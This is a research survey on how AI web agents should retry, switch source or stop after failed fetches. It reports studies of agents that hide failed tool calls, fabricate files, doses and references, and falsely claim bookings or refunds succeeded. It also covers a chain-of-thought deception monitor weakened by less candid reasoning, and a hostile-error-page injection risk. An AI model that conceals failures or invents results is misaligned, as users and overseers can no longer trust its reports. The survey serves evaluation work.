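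However, the refusal score is hard to compare between models, because the score an agent would get by declining every question depends on i, the share of questions for which it lacks a fact. Its recall would be 1 and its precision i, so its F1 would be 2i / (1 + i). Doubao-1.6-Flash lacked a fact for 45.5% of the questions, so it would have scored 62.5% by never answering, which is higher than its actual score. GPT-5 would have scored 34.7% the same way. Song and colleagues reduce this problem in their overall score, which also rewards agents for obtaining the necessary facts.

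Agents can keep searching even when they judge the results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced a search tool's results with paragraphs from unrelated questions and asked the agents, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful. Seven agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven gave an answer on at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they usually searched until they ran out of steps.

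Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the software forced it to answer, it was right on 114, or 40%. Letting models answer from memory did not reliably fix this. It barely changed the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it made Qwen3-8B stop too early. In tests where the search tool recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the questions before seeing a real result.

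This seems to be the opposite of what Chandradevan and colleagues saw, since their Qwen3-8B usually searched only once or twice and then gave a wrong answer. However, the two studies used different prompts and different passages. Chandradevan and colleagues used the best matches from 21 million passages, which looked like answers, whereas a paragraph from an unrelated question is obviously useless. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tested useless passages on the right topic, agents recognised them as useless less often, and agents using some models answered more often after five of them.

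## When should an agent retry, change the request, switch source or stop?

An agent should retry a failed fetch only if the problem may clear on its own, and seldom more than two or three times. For other failures, it should correct the address, render the page in a browser or try another source. Sometimes it can only tell the user what went wrong.

| What came back | Next step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
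| 429 | Wait as long as the server asks, then repeat the request | Use another source |
| 503, timeout or broken connection | Wait briefly, then repeat the request | Use another source |
| Malformed address or no DNS record | Correct the address from a search result or the linking page | Search for the page by its title |
| 404 or 410 | Check the address, then search for the page's new location | Report that the page seems to be gone |
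| 401 | Look for a public source | Report that the page needs a login |
| 403, or a bot check with status 200 | Use another source | Report that the site refused access |
| Shell with status 200 | Render the page | Use another source |
| The wrong page or an old copy, with status 200 | Search again for the right page | Report what the page is and how old it is |

The status code is only a guide to the cause. Some sites return a 429 or a 503 to every automated visitor, so waiting won't help. A rate limit can also look like a network fault, because *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that defines 429, allows servers to drop connections instead of sending the code.

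### How long to wait

A server can state how long to wait in an optional response line called Retry-After. According to http.dev, a reference site for web developers, the value is either a number of seconds or a date, and servers also send the line with a 503 and with some redirects. In Nottingham and Fielding's example, a site that allows 50 requests an hour sends "Retry-After: 3600", which means the client should wait an hour. If a user is waiting for a ticket price, the agent should then go to another source at once. It can decide this only if the fetch tool passes on the waiting time along with the status code.

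The standard for 429 gives no schedule for responses without Retry-After. The usual convention is exponential backoff with jitter, which *HTTP 429 Too Many Requests*, a help page for developers, recommends. The client doubles its waiting time after each failure, up to a limit. If b is the first wait and M the limit, the wait before retry k is

wait(k) = min(M, b × 2^(k − 1))

With b = 1 second, the waits are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Jitter means adding a random amount to each wait, or drawing the wait at random from a range. Without jitter, a thousand clients that failed at the same moment would all retry together and overload the server again.

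The fetch tool can handle these waits better than the model can. Many agents have no clock and can't pause between calls, and each retry by the model adds another round to the loop.

### How many times to retry

Suppose half of all faults are persistent, and each retry clears a transient fault half of the time. Every failed retry is then evidence that the fault is persistent. Let p be the share of persistent faults and s the chance that a transient fault survives a retry. After n failed retries,

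P(persistent) = p / (p + (1 − p)sⁿ)

| Failed retries | Chance that the fault is persistent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 6% |

Three retries resolve seven eighths of the transient faults, and a fourth would recover only about 3 fetches in 100. After the third retry fails, the agent should switch to another source unless the page is irreplaceable.

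The share of failures that are persistent depends on the status code. If only 20% of 503s are persistent, the chance that a failure is persistent reaches 67% after three failed retries, the same as after one failure in the table, so another attempt may be worthwhile. If 95% of 404s are persistent, even the first retry has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding. These shares are invented, but an operator could estimate them from its logs, preferably for each site, because a site that has refused the last five fetches will probably refuse the sixth.

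The formula also shows why an agent should wait between retries. During a ten-minute outage, every retry in the first ten seconds will fail, so s is close to 1 for retries in quick succession. With s = 0.9, three failures raise the chance of a persistent fault only from 50% to 58%.

### Requests that change something

Downloading a page twice is normally harmless. But if a request to book a museum ticket times out, the server may have completed the booking even though the reply never arrived, and a retry could book a second ticket. The HTTP standard (Fielding et al.) calls a request idempotent if sending it several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. Clients should not automatically repeat any other request unless they know that repetition is safe.

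An agent that only reads pages rarely risks repeating an action when it retries, though some links confirm an order or cancel a subscription as soon as they are opened. An agent that fills in forms often faces this risk. After a timeout, it should check whether the action went through before retrying, for instance by opening the list of bookings.

Experiments on retrying mostly leave out the risk that a call took effect even though it returned an error. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes this never happens, so an agent in the benchmark can safely repeat a timed-out order. Agents that score well there could still place duplicate orders with a real shop.

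### Agents retry better than they switch

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, also tests whether agents choose the right next step. It has 400 tasks, each a chain of calls to simulated tools. A fault is either explicit or hidden in a normal-looking result, and either transient or permanent. An agent recovers if it repeats a call after a transient fault, takes another route around a permanent one, or stops when no other route exists.

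With a prompt that warned of possible failures, the nine models recovered on average from 81.4% of explicit transient faults but only 38.1% of explicit permanent ones. Both kinds come with an error message, but repeating a call after a transient fault takes no planning, while finding a new route or deciding to stop after a permanent one does. Agents did best when the benchmark offered a direct substitute for the failed tool, and worse when there was only one route or many interacting routes.

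Larger models were not much better at recovery. Across the six open models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in tasks completed without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. This is only a loose trend, since it comes from six models by different developers.

Browser agents often make the opposite mistake and give up too soon. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) used a program between the browser and the website to replace pages with a network error or a server error (status 500). The study tested agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three sets of web tasks, then added an instruction to refresh the page after a transient error.

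| Tasks completed | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks on copies of sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks on replicas of popular sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks on live sites) | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to about 3 after either error, because the agent declared the task impossible instead of refreshing the page, as a person would have. The instruction recovered roughly half of the loss there.

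On REAL, it tripled the length of runs with network errors, from 6.3 to 19.0 steps, but did not increase the number of completed tasks. WebVoyager's near-complete recovery is somewhat uncertain, because Kara and colleagues give the improvement after server errors as 0.25% in their text but 11 points in their table.

### Advice that the agent cannot follow

An error message can tell the agent what to do next, but many are written for human developers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines 3,001 error messages from 150 popular tool servers built on the Model Context Protocol. Of these messages, 949 include a recommended next step, and half of those steps depend on something the server can't determine, such as whether the caller has a terminal. For login problems, 62 of 67 recommended steps involve running a command, editing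 a configuration or opening a web page. For rate limits, 20 of 30 are to wait and retry, and none specifies which call to repeat.

Xu and Wu measured the effect by interrupting tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard with a failed call and varying only the error text. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, then continued with only the task's own tools. The table shows how often the models completed the step, averaged across all five.

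| Error text | Expired login | Rate limit | Missing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| The cause alone | 82% | 5% | 0% |
| The cause and a step the agent can't carry out, such as a terminal command | 45% | 8% | 0% |
| The cause and a correct but vague step, such as "Wait before retrying." | 84% | 6% | 28% |
| The cause and the name of the tool to call | 84% | 88% | 53% |

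Agents did worse when the message recommended a step they couldn't take than when it gave no advice. More than half of the runs ended without a repair when the message recommended a terminal command, even though the agents had a login tool and had used it earlier in the same conversation. The repair rate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model tested, fell from 75% to 6%, usually because it asked the user to sign in. GPT-5.5's rate fell only from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally, which is consistent with OpenAI's advice to developers. All five models come from one company, so the pattern may not hold for other companies' models.

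In the rate-limit column, an uninformative message did far better than an accurate one because agents that knew about the limit stopped, while the others tried the call again. The repeated call always worked at once in this test, since the software enforced no wait. On a real website, an immediate retry could fail again or prolong the block, so an agent without a clock has a fair reason to stop. The 6% therefore partly reflects caution that the test counts as failure. Even so, a message that names the call and the waiting time is clearly better than one that leaves the agent to work out whether it may retry.

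The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the agent's own call was wrong, such as sending "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number. The recovery rate stayed within four points of the rate for "Operation failed." The agent could see the mistake in its own request. That wouldn't apply to the people-search service described earlier, because an agent can't work out the permitted values from its request.

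A developer who can't change someone else's server can filter its error messages. Xu and Wu had the small model GPT-6 Luna delete every recommended step before the agent read the error, which brought the rate of recovery from an expired login back up to 82%. The same filter would do harm after a rate limit or a missing permission, because the recommended step is the useful part of those messages.

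A fetch tool's error message should recommend only steps that the agent can take with its tools. For example, "The site limits requests. Call fetch again with this address in 30 seconds, or search for another source" works whether or not the agent can wait.

### The place of the error in the conversation

The same error can also have different effects depending on where it stands in the prompt. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They presented each failed call in five ways:

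- the original error message, with nothing added;
- the original message with a sentence of guidance at the end, for instance that the failure is temporary and a retry should work;
- a note in the user's earlier message that restates the error and gives the guidance, with the failed call deleted;
- the same note in a new user message, with the failed call kept;
- the same note in a new user message, with the failed call deleted.

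The original message often failed to prompt a retry after temporary errors. In the first round, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, never did. When the note replaced the failed call, all six models repeated the call every time.

But deleting the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models. When no retry could fix an error, the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 95% of cases with the original message, 2% when the failed call was deleted and a note was put in the earlier message, and 100% when the failed call was kept and the note came in a new message after it. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B rarely stopped even with the original message. With the failed call deleted, explicitly ordering the model not to call any tool again had no effect in 60 attempts. A new user message after the failed call made it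 stop in 59 of 60.

Woo and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the failed call and adding a new message. On the synthetic tasks, nearly all of the advantage over putting the note in the earlier message comes from the two Llama models. Without them, the two versions differ by 0.2 points or less. On failures inserted into real coding sessions, keeping the history gave a clear advantage with Qwen3.6-27B but not with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the only other model tested on them.

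They then built the new message into an inference engine, the software that runs the model, so the engine would detect errors from their text and add the guidance automatically. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from temporary faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The tests used only ToolMaze's simplest tasks, which have a single route. A "pass" on a permanent fault meant the agent stopped, not that it finished the task.

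The engine often failed to classify the error. Its rules supplied the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program that was given the exact type of each fault and put the guidance in the original tool message outscored the engine by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 points with the larger ones. Identifying the fault evidently matters more than putting the message in the best position, and the fetch tool usually has more information about the fault than any later program.

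The engine made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where agents sometimes called the same tool three or more times in a row. For visible errors, the changes were −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. There was little to gain because losing a tool is the only visible error that clearly harms the outcome of those tasks. The engine gives no guidance for that error because its rules classify it as ambiguous.

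A small test with a coding agent more closely resembled a failed web fetch. The agent had to download data from a service that always returned a 403 error and asked for an access token. With the added message, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B made 7.7 requests on average and wrote a file of invented results in a third of its runs, while Qwen3-32B averaged 3.8 requests and invented results in half. These shares are rough because each model had only six tasks.

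The method poses a particular risk for web agents because the note copies the tool's error text, which may come from the website, into a message that appears to come from the user. A hostile site could therefore put instructions in its error page that carry more authority than a normal tool result. Woo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

### A record of what has worked before

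An agent could also learn from earlier failures which tools recover and which have substitutes. Chen and colleagues tested this in BENCH2ROBUST, which adds faults to existing benchmarks, mainly customer-service tasks. The tasks fall into three cases. In the first, the original tool still works and retrying can succeed. In the second, BENCH2ROBUST blocks a tool for the whole task, and the agent must switch to an equivalent one. In the third, every route is blocked and the agent should hand over to a person.

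Without this control, a benchmark can make an agent that retries everything look robust just because a random fault happened to disappear on the second call. An agent that sensibly switches source gains nothing in that case.

The faults lowered scores in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The test is deliberately harsh, since about 40% of ordinary calls could fail or return altered data, up to a limit of five faults per task.

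The remedy, called Bayesian Tool Memory, is a block of text in the system prompt. It lists the substitutes for each tool and gives rules, such as to retry once before switching and to hand over only after trying both. It also estimates, for each tool and type of error, how often a task has succeeded after that error. If α counts the successes and β the failures, both with small starting values, the estimate is

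P(task succeeds after this error) = α / (α + β)

If a fetch tool has received ten 403 errors, two of them in tasks that still succeeded, starting values of 1 give 3/12, or 25%. This figure is based on whether whole tasks succeeded, so it does not show that a retry caused the success.

Chen and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-4B with the memory in its prompt, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They then tested the model on 402 new retail tasks, with and without the memory.

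| Qwen3-4B | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, with extra substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, without memory | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The memory helped more than the training, and it doesn't require access to the model's parameters. Most of its effect came from its simplest parts, the substitutes and rules. In a separate test on all the retail tasks, including those used for training, these two parts alone raised the score from 23.2% to 33.7%. The statistics alone raised it to 24.9%, and combining all three raised it to 37.8%. A developer could write a similar list for a fetch tool in an afternoon, with rules such as rendering the page when a static fetch returns only a shell, or searching for another source when the site refuses the request.

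Updating the statistics after every task raised the last figure to 41.6%, but the updates relied on the benchmark's check of whether each task had succeeded, which agents seldom have in real use. The memory also made the agent work longer and increased its token use under faults by more than half.

The experiment gives little evidence about when an agent should give up. Chen and colleagues included training tasks with every route blocked, but didn't reward the model for stopping correctly. They withheld that reward because it might have taught the model to hand over to a person too early, which the original model already did. In one example, the original model's first call returned garbled output, and it transferred the customer to a person without trying the other way to look up the account. The final test left out the fully blocked tasks because the underlying benchmarks can't score them.

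### When there is no error to react to

Every method above works only after a failure has been detected. The engine by Woo and colleagues adds its note only when a rule detects an error, a program must detect an error before it can send a better-worded message, and the retry formula counts only detected failures. If a bot check arrives with status 200, the code for success, it triggers none of these methods.

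The results by type of fault support this. In BENCH2ROBUST, the memory raised the share of successful tasks by 25 percentage points after server errors and 20 points after timeouts, but the score fell from 33.8% to 29.2% when the tool returned a plausible number that was 10% to 25% off. Training raised the score on these wrong numbers by 10.5 points, so the weakness may not be permanent. Chen and colleagues don't establish what the trained model did differently.

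ToolMaze shows a similar gap. Even with a warning in the prompt, average recovery from transient faults was about 54 points lower when the fault was hidden in a normal-looking result than when it came with an error message. The warning's effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on hidden transient faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, but Qwen3.5-35B's rose only from 6.25% to 7.5%.

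An agent can detect an outdated page only from a different source or a date on the page. Fetching the page again doesn't help, because a stored copy of an old price list will contain the same price both times. A bot check is easier to deal with, because the fetch tool can recognise it and return an error. The agent can then treat it as an ordinary refusal and look for the price elsewhere.

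## Do agents tell users that a page could not be read?

Agents often don't tell users that a page could not be read. In a 2025 experiment with 11 models, agents usually gave no sign that a file had failed to open or download. OpenAI's recent models report a missing search tool much more often, but its newest ones are more likely to fail to mention some other obstacles.

A correct answer can still hide a failed fetch. Suppose a museum's website blocks the agent, which then finds a ticket price of €12 on a travel blog and presents it as the museum's price. The price may be right, and it did come from a tool. But the user doesn't know that the agent never read the official page, so they have no reason to check whether the price is current.

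### Broken tools and missing files

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents disclose such problems. The title compares the agent to an employee who hides bad news from a superior. The 200 tasks cover fields such as medicine, law and economics. The agents ran in smolagents, one of the frameworks whose prompts Sethi and colleagues tested. Their web search worked, but many of their file-reading tools were broken and returned an error message.

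Let g be the user's goal, τ the record of what the agent did, and R its final report. The function Φ equals 1 if the record or report indicates that the agent reached the goal, and 0 if it doesn't. Guo and colleagues speak of upward deception when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

This can only happen when the report describes a success but the record shows a failure. In practice, GPT-5 judged simpler questions, such as whether the final answer mentioned the failure.

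| Task | What went wrong | What the judge counted | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a file | The reading tools did not work | No mention of the failure | 62.5% | GPT-4.1 27.5%, Kimi K2 97.5% |
| Answer from a file | The file lacked the information | No mention of the gap | 76.4% | Llama 3.1 405B 55.0%, Kimi K2 90.0% |
| Answer from a file | Only another file with a similar name was readable | Use of the other file without saying so | 53.6% | Llama 3.1 405B 2.5%, GLM-4.5 90.0% |
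| Download a document, then do a second task | There was no download tool | No mention of the failure | 72.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.0%, two models 97.5% |
| Download a document, then do a second task | The document did not exist | No mention of the failure | 58.4% | GPT-5 0%, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus 82.5% |

The averages are calculated from the 11 models' individual rates. Guo and colleagues report a slightly higher average for the last row, 60.68%. All the individual rates in the table are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with one run on each of 40 tasks. With 40 runs, chance alone could shift a model's rate by up to about 15 points in either direction.

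Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and about 45% of the tasks where the document didn't exist. In the museum's case, the user would find a file called "prices.pdf" with prices that the agent had made up. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues count as honest.

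They also report that agents gave a made-up answer to the second task in 97% and 90% of the relevant cases. The percentages imply that the number of cases counted differs between models, which suggests that the figures cover only runs in which the agent had already failed to report the missing download. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100% on this measure, although it reported the problem in 70% of the tasks without a download tool.

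The researchers caused the failures in these tasks, so there is no doubt about what went wrong. The tasks use files instead of web pages, but most have a close equivalent on the web: a fetch that returns an error, a page without the answer, a substitute source and a dead link.

### How the user's instructions affect disclosure

The rates here are high, although Sethi and colleagues found almost no dishonest answers after explicit errors. One reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues count silence about the failure, even if the agent makes no false statement. Another is the wording of the tasks, which Guo and colleagues varied for three models. The table shows how often the agents failed to disclose the problem before and after each change.

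| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tasks: no fixed answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Download tasks: no second task | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Download tasks: no hints about the document's content | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Reading tasks: told not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

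Many of the reading tasks required answers in a fixed format, such as one option from a list or a Python dictionary. Developers often require a fixed format so that a program can process the answer, but this may leave the agent nowhere to report a failure. Including a status field, like the line that Sethi and colleagues added, would avoid the problem.

When the agents had no second task, they reported failed downloads somewhat more often, perhaps because they had no other result to present. But they fabricated files just as often, or slightly more often.

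The explicit instruction removed between 40% and 61% of the undisclosed failures, which is a lot for a few sentences in a prompt. Guo and colleagues describe its effect as limited, which is fair given that even the best of the three models still left a quarter of the failures undisclosed. They did not test the instruction on the download tasks, where agents fabricated whole files, or measure whether it makes agents report problems when the tools work.

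### Is "deception" the right word?

To deceive someone usually means to try to make them believe something false. The formula above does not test for intent, because it compares only the report with the record. Guo and colleagues write that the behaviour can arise without any aim to deceive. They suggest it happens because training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and because a tool error often reaches the model as a short text with no instructions for handling it.

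Some of the examples are hard to explain as simple oversights. One agent could not find a dose for the blood thinner Xarelto but still gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. The logs of such runs contain lines like "Dose found: None" just before the confident answer. The agent had enough information to report the failure honestly, and its answer contradicts its own log. The log doesn't show why the model gave that answer.

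Other cases in the count are much weaker. If a user asks for one letter from a list and the agent replies "B", it has followed the instructions, which left no room for an explanation. Removing the format requirement lowered the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus by 40 points, so much of its original rate was probably due to following the format.

The choice between "deception" and "undisclosed failure" matters because the two terms suggest different remedies. If agents hid failures on purpose, an honesty instruction might only teach them to hide failures better. If they are following a format or a habit from training, a clearer instruction or a place to report the failure should help. The experiments fit this second explanation better, so "undisclosed failure" is a more accurate name for most of what Guo and colleagues measured. "Deception" is easier to defend when an agent writes a medical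 record and claims to have downloaded it, because the agent is then making a false claim about its own action.

OpenAI's definition of "deception" also doesn't require intent. It covers any response to the user in which the model "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took".

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

That definition comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classified 61% of responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The rate also fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks, and from 87% to 9% on questions about a missing image.

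OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for such situations by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting what it could not do. In some of these tasks, the tools were switched off or returned error codes. The test therefore resembles the training, and the result shows that a model can learn to report this kind of failure. It is weaker evidence about bot-check pages returned with status 200, because a disabled tool and an error code both signal a failure and status 200 does not.

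GPT-5 did much worse in some of the tasks by Guo and colleagues. It failed to mention the problem in 62.5% of the tasks with broken reading tools and 72.5% of those without a download tool, but in none of those with a nonexistent document. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI's training for GPT-5's better behaviour on both kinds of download task. When the document existed, however, GPT-5 was better only in that it rarely fabricated files (5%). It failed to mention the failed download about as often as the average model. A model that reports broken tools in one test can evidently stay silent about them in a similar one.

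OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitoring program checked the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The monitor's accuracy may not be the same in ordinary conversations, where deception may be rarer than in the dataset. The flagged responses include many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so the 2.1% does not show how often gpt-5-thinking hid a failed fetch.

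A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simpler test. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, such as claims about checks the model never ran, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra.

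A ratio alone shows little about how often users meet the problem, since a fall from 50% to 5% and one from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold. It also can't extend the series from 61% to 11%, because the GPT-5 test counted deceptive responses and this one counts missing acknowledgements. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such behaviour, so people who use those products may see fewer undisclosed failures than the tests found. An agent built without similar instructions is closer to the test conditions.

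OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. That makes the method behind the 2.1% figure less reliable for newer models, because a monitor can only flag what the model writes down.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its software agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A missing file is similar to a page that won't load, so the result suggests that developers should test disclosure again whenever they change models. All these results come from the company that sells the models, though this one is unfavorable to it.

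### Recorded runs of research agents

When researchers break a tool on purpose, they know what went wrong. Runs recorded on the live web are more realistic, but someone has to work out afterwards why each answer failed.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) classified every step taken by an agent that had only a search tool and a fetch tool. The agent ran on the open model MiroThinker-30B and answered about 400 questions from four benchmarks.

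| Benchmark | Steps | Site blocked the agent | Page did not exist | Unreadable type of content | Share of all steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4,666 | 392 | 0 | 5 | 8.5% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 6,170 | 437 | 1 | 8 | 7.2% | 42% |
| GAIA, text only | 4,362 | 30 | 39 | 61 | 3.0% | 63% |
| XBench-DS | 4,376 | 268 | 2 | 13 | 6.5% | 73% |

Together, these three kinds of failure affected 6.4% of the steps, or about three steps per question, and nine in ten of these failures were blocks. The failure rate for fetches alone must be higher, because the steps also include searches. Yu and colleagues identified blocks from signs in the logs such as a 403 error or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots). They would probably have counted a shell or a homepage sent in place of the right page as a normal result.

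The agent answered 73% of the XBench-DS questions correctly even though it often met blocked pages. Agents can usually find the information elsewhere, so they don't need to report every failed fetch. If a travel blog blocks an agent and it then reads the museum's own price page, the user gains nothing from hearing about the blog. The agent should mention a failure that left a gap in the answer or forced it to use a weaker source. The step counts do not show how often failures had either effect, because Yu and colleagues did not link the failed fetches to the final answers or to what the agent told the user.

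Yu and colleagues also examined research agents, which write long reports from many sources. They found that 25 of 100 reports by an agent running on GPT-5 contained claims the retrieved evidence did not support, compared with 80 of 100 by an agent running on Step-3.5-Flash. The agents differ in software as well as model, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of these agents' fetches failed. An unsupported claim might have followed a blocked page, a page without the necessary facts, or no search at all.

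In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in about 1,000 reports into 14 categories. The largest category, "strategic content fabrication", made up 18.95% of all faults and covers invented facts, methods or references that make a report look professional. Another 16.30% were failures to gather enough outside information. No category covers pages that failed to load, so such a failure could have led to faults in either of these categories or in several others.

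Two of their examples are more relevant to the question. Perplexity Deep Research had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors, using data from scientific databases. It could not reach the databases but kept to its original plan and filled each section with content of its own. In the other, a report on AI in psychotherapy cited 24 references and stated that it had checked them all, but some of the links did not work or led to entries that did not exist. The claim was false, but the agent may never have tried to open the dead links, in which case, unlike in the corrosion example, it had no access failure to report.

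Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that insufficient information gathering and fabrication tended to occur together, which is consistent with agents inventing what they could not retrieve. But some tasks would have encouraged fabrication even if every page had loaded. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent with only web tools cannot conduct.

Some of the fabrication labels may also be wrong. Language models did much of the labelling, using written analyses of each report. In a published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed a report on the note-taking app Obsidian and called two dates in July 2025 "entirely false future events", although the study appeared in December 2025. It also said that a feature called Obsidian Bases was invented, but Obsidian introduced a feature with that name in 2025. The model apparently mistook events after its training for fabrications.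 Web agents' reports are especially likely to be mislabelled in this way, because people use the agents to find recent information.

### False claims of success

When an agent's task is to change something, such as a flight booking, researchers can check a database to see whether it did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used this method to study 9,876 recorded customer-service runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, an airline agent told the customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

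Of the 1,730 failed runs, 35.6% ended with a claim of success and 43.5% with an honest response, such as an apology or a transfer to a person. The rest were unclear. The share of failed runs in which a model falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning tended to include arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

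The share of success claims that are false is more relevant to users. There were 616 false claims and 8,146 successful runs, so if every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of success claims were false.

Advani identified false claims by looking for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" in the closing message. A person agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 failed runs. However, a run counts as failed whenever the final database differs from the expected one, so an agent that made a refund of the wrong amount could count as having falsely claimed success.

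In the telecom tasks, 3% of failures ended in a false claim, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. Advani notes that only one set of tasks allowed this, so other differences could explain the gap. On the web, a user could make a similar check by opening the cited page.

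A second set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for music, payments and shopping. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and recorded their own success or failure in a database, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. Excluding runs in which the agent stopped without recording a result, agents claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs. The share was highest for the music app (94.5%), where the tasks mostly involve reading, and lowest for shopping (65.2%), where the agent has to place orders.

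None of these runs involved fetching web pages, and Advani leaves open whether the results apply to web browsing. Some runs may also have failed for reasons other than a broken tool, such as the agent misunderstanding a request or applying the wrong rule. The study therefore shows that agents often claim success after failing, but it does not show how often an unreadable page is the reason.

A second model that reads the conversation is often misled in the same way as the user. Advani asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed its task and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. A simple program based on word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. By flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program caught 72% of the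 false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the program's flags were false alarms. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of success. Guo and colleagues gave their judge an easier task. They knew which tool was broken, so the judge could check whether the answer mentioned it. An operator can run the same check on a real agent only if the fetch tool records which pages failed.

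## Which safeguards catch unusable pages and unsupported answers?

Simple checks on the fetched page catch most unusable pages and add little overhead. Checks on the final answer catch many invented values, and training can make an agent more willing to say that it found nothing. None of these safeguards reliably catches partial data that looks complete.

They act at different points: on the page before the agent reads it, on the tool's result as it enters the conversation, on the answer before the user sees it, or on the model during training. (A schema that lists the permitted values acts even earlier, by stopping a bad request before it goes out.)

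### Checks on the page

Zhang tested several detectors on static responses with status 200. The simplest counts characters, since shells, bot checks and block pages tend to be short. Others look for typical block phrases or for a redirect from an inner page to the homepage.

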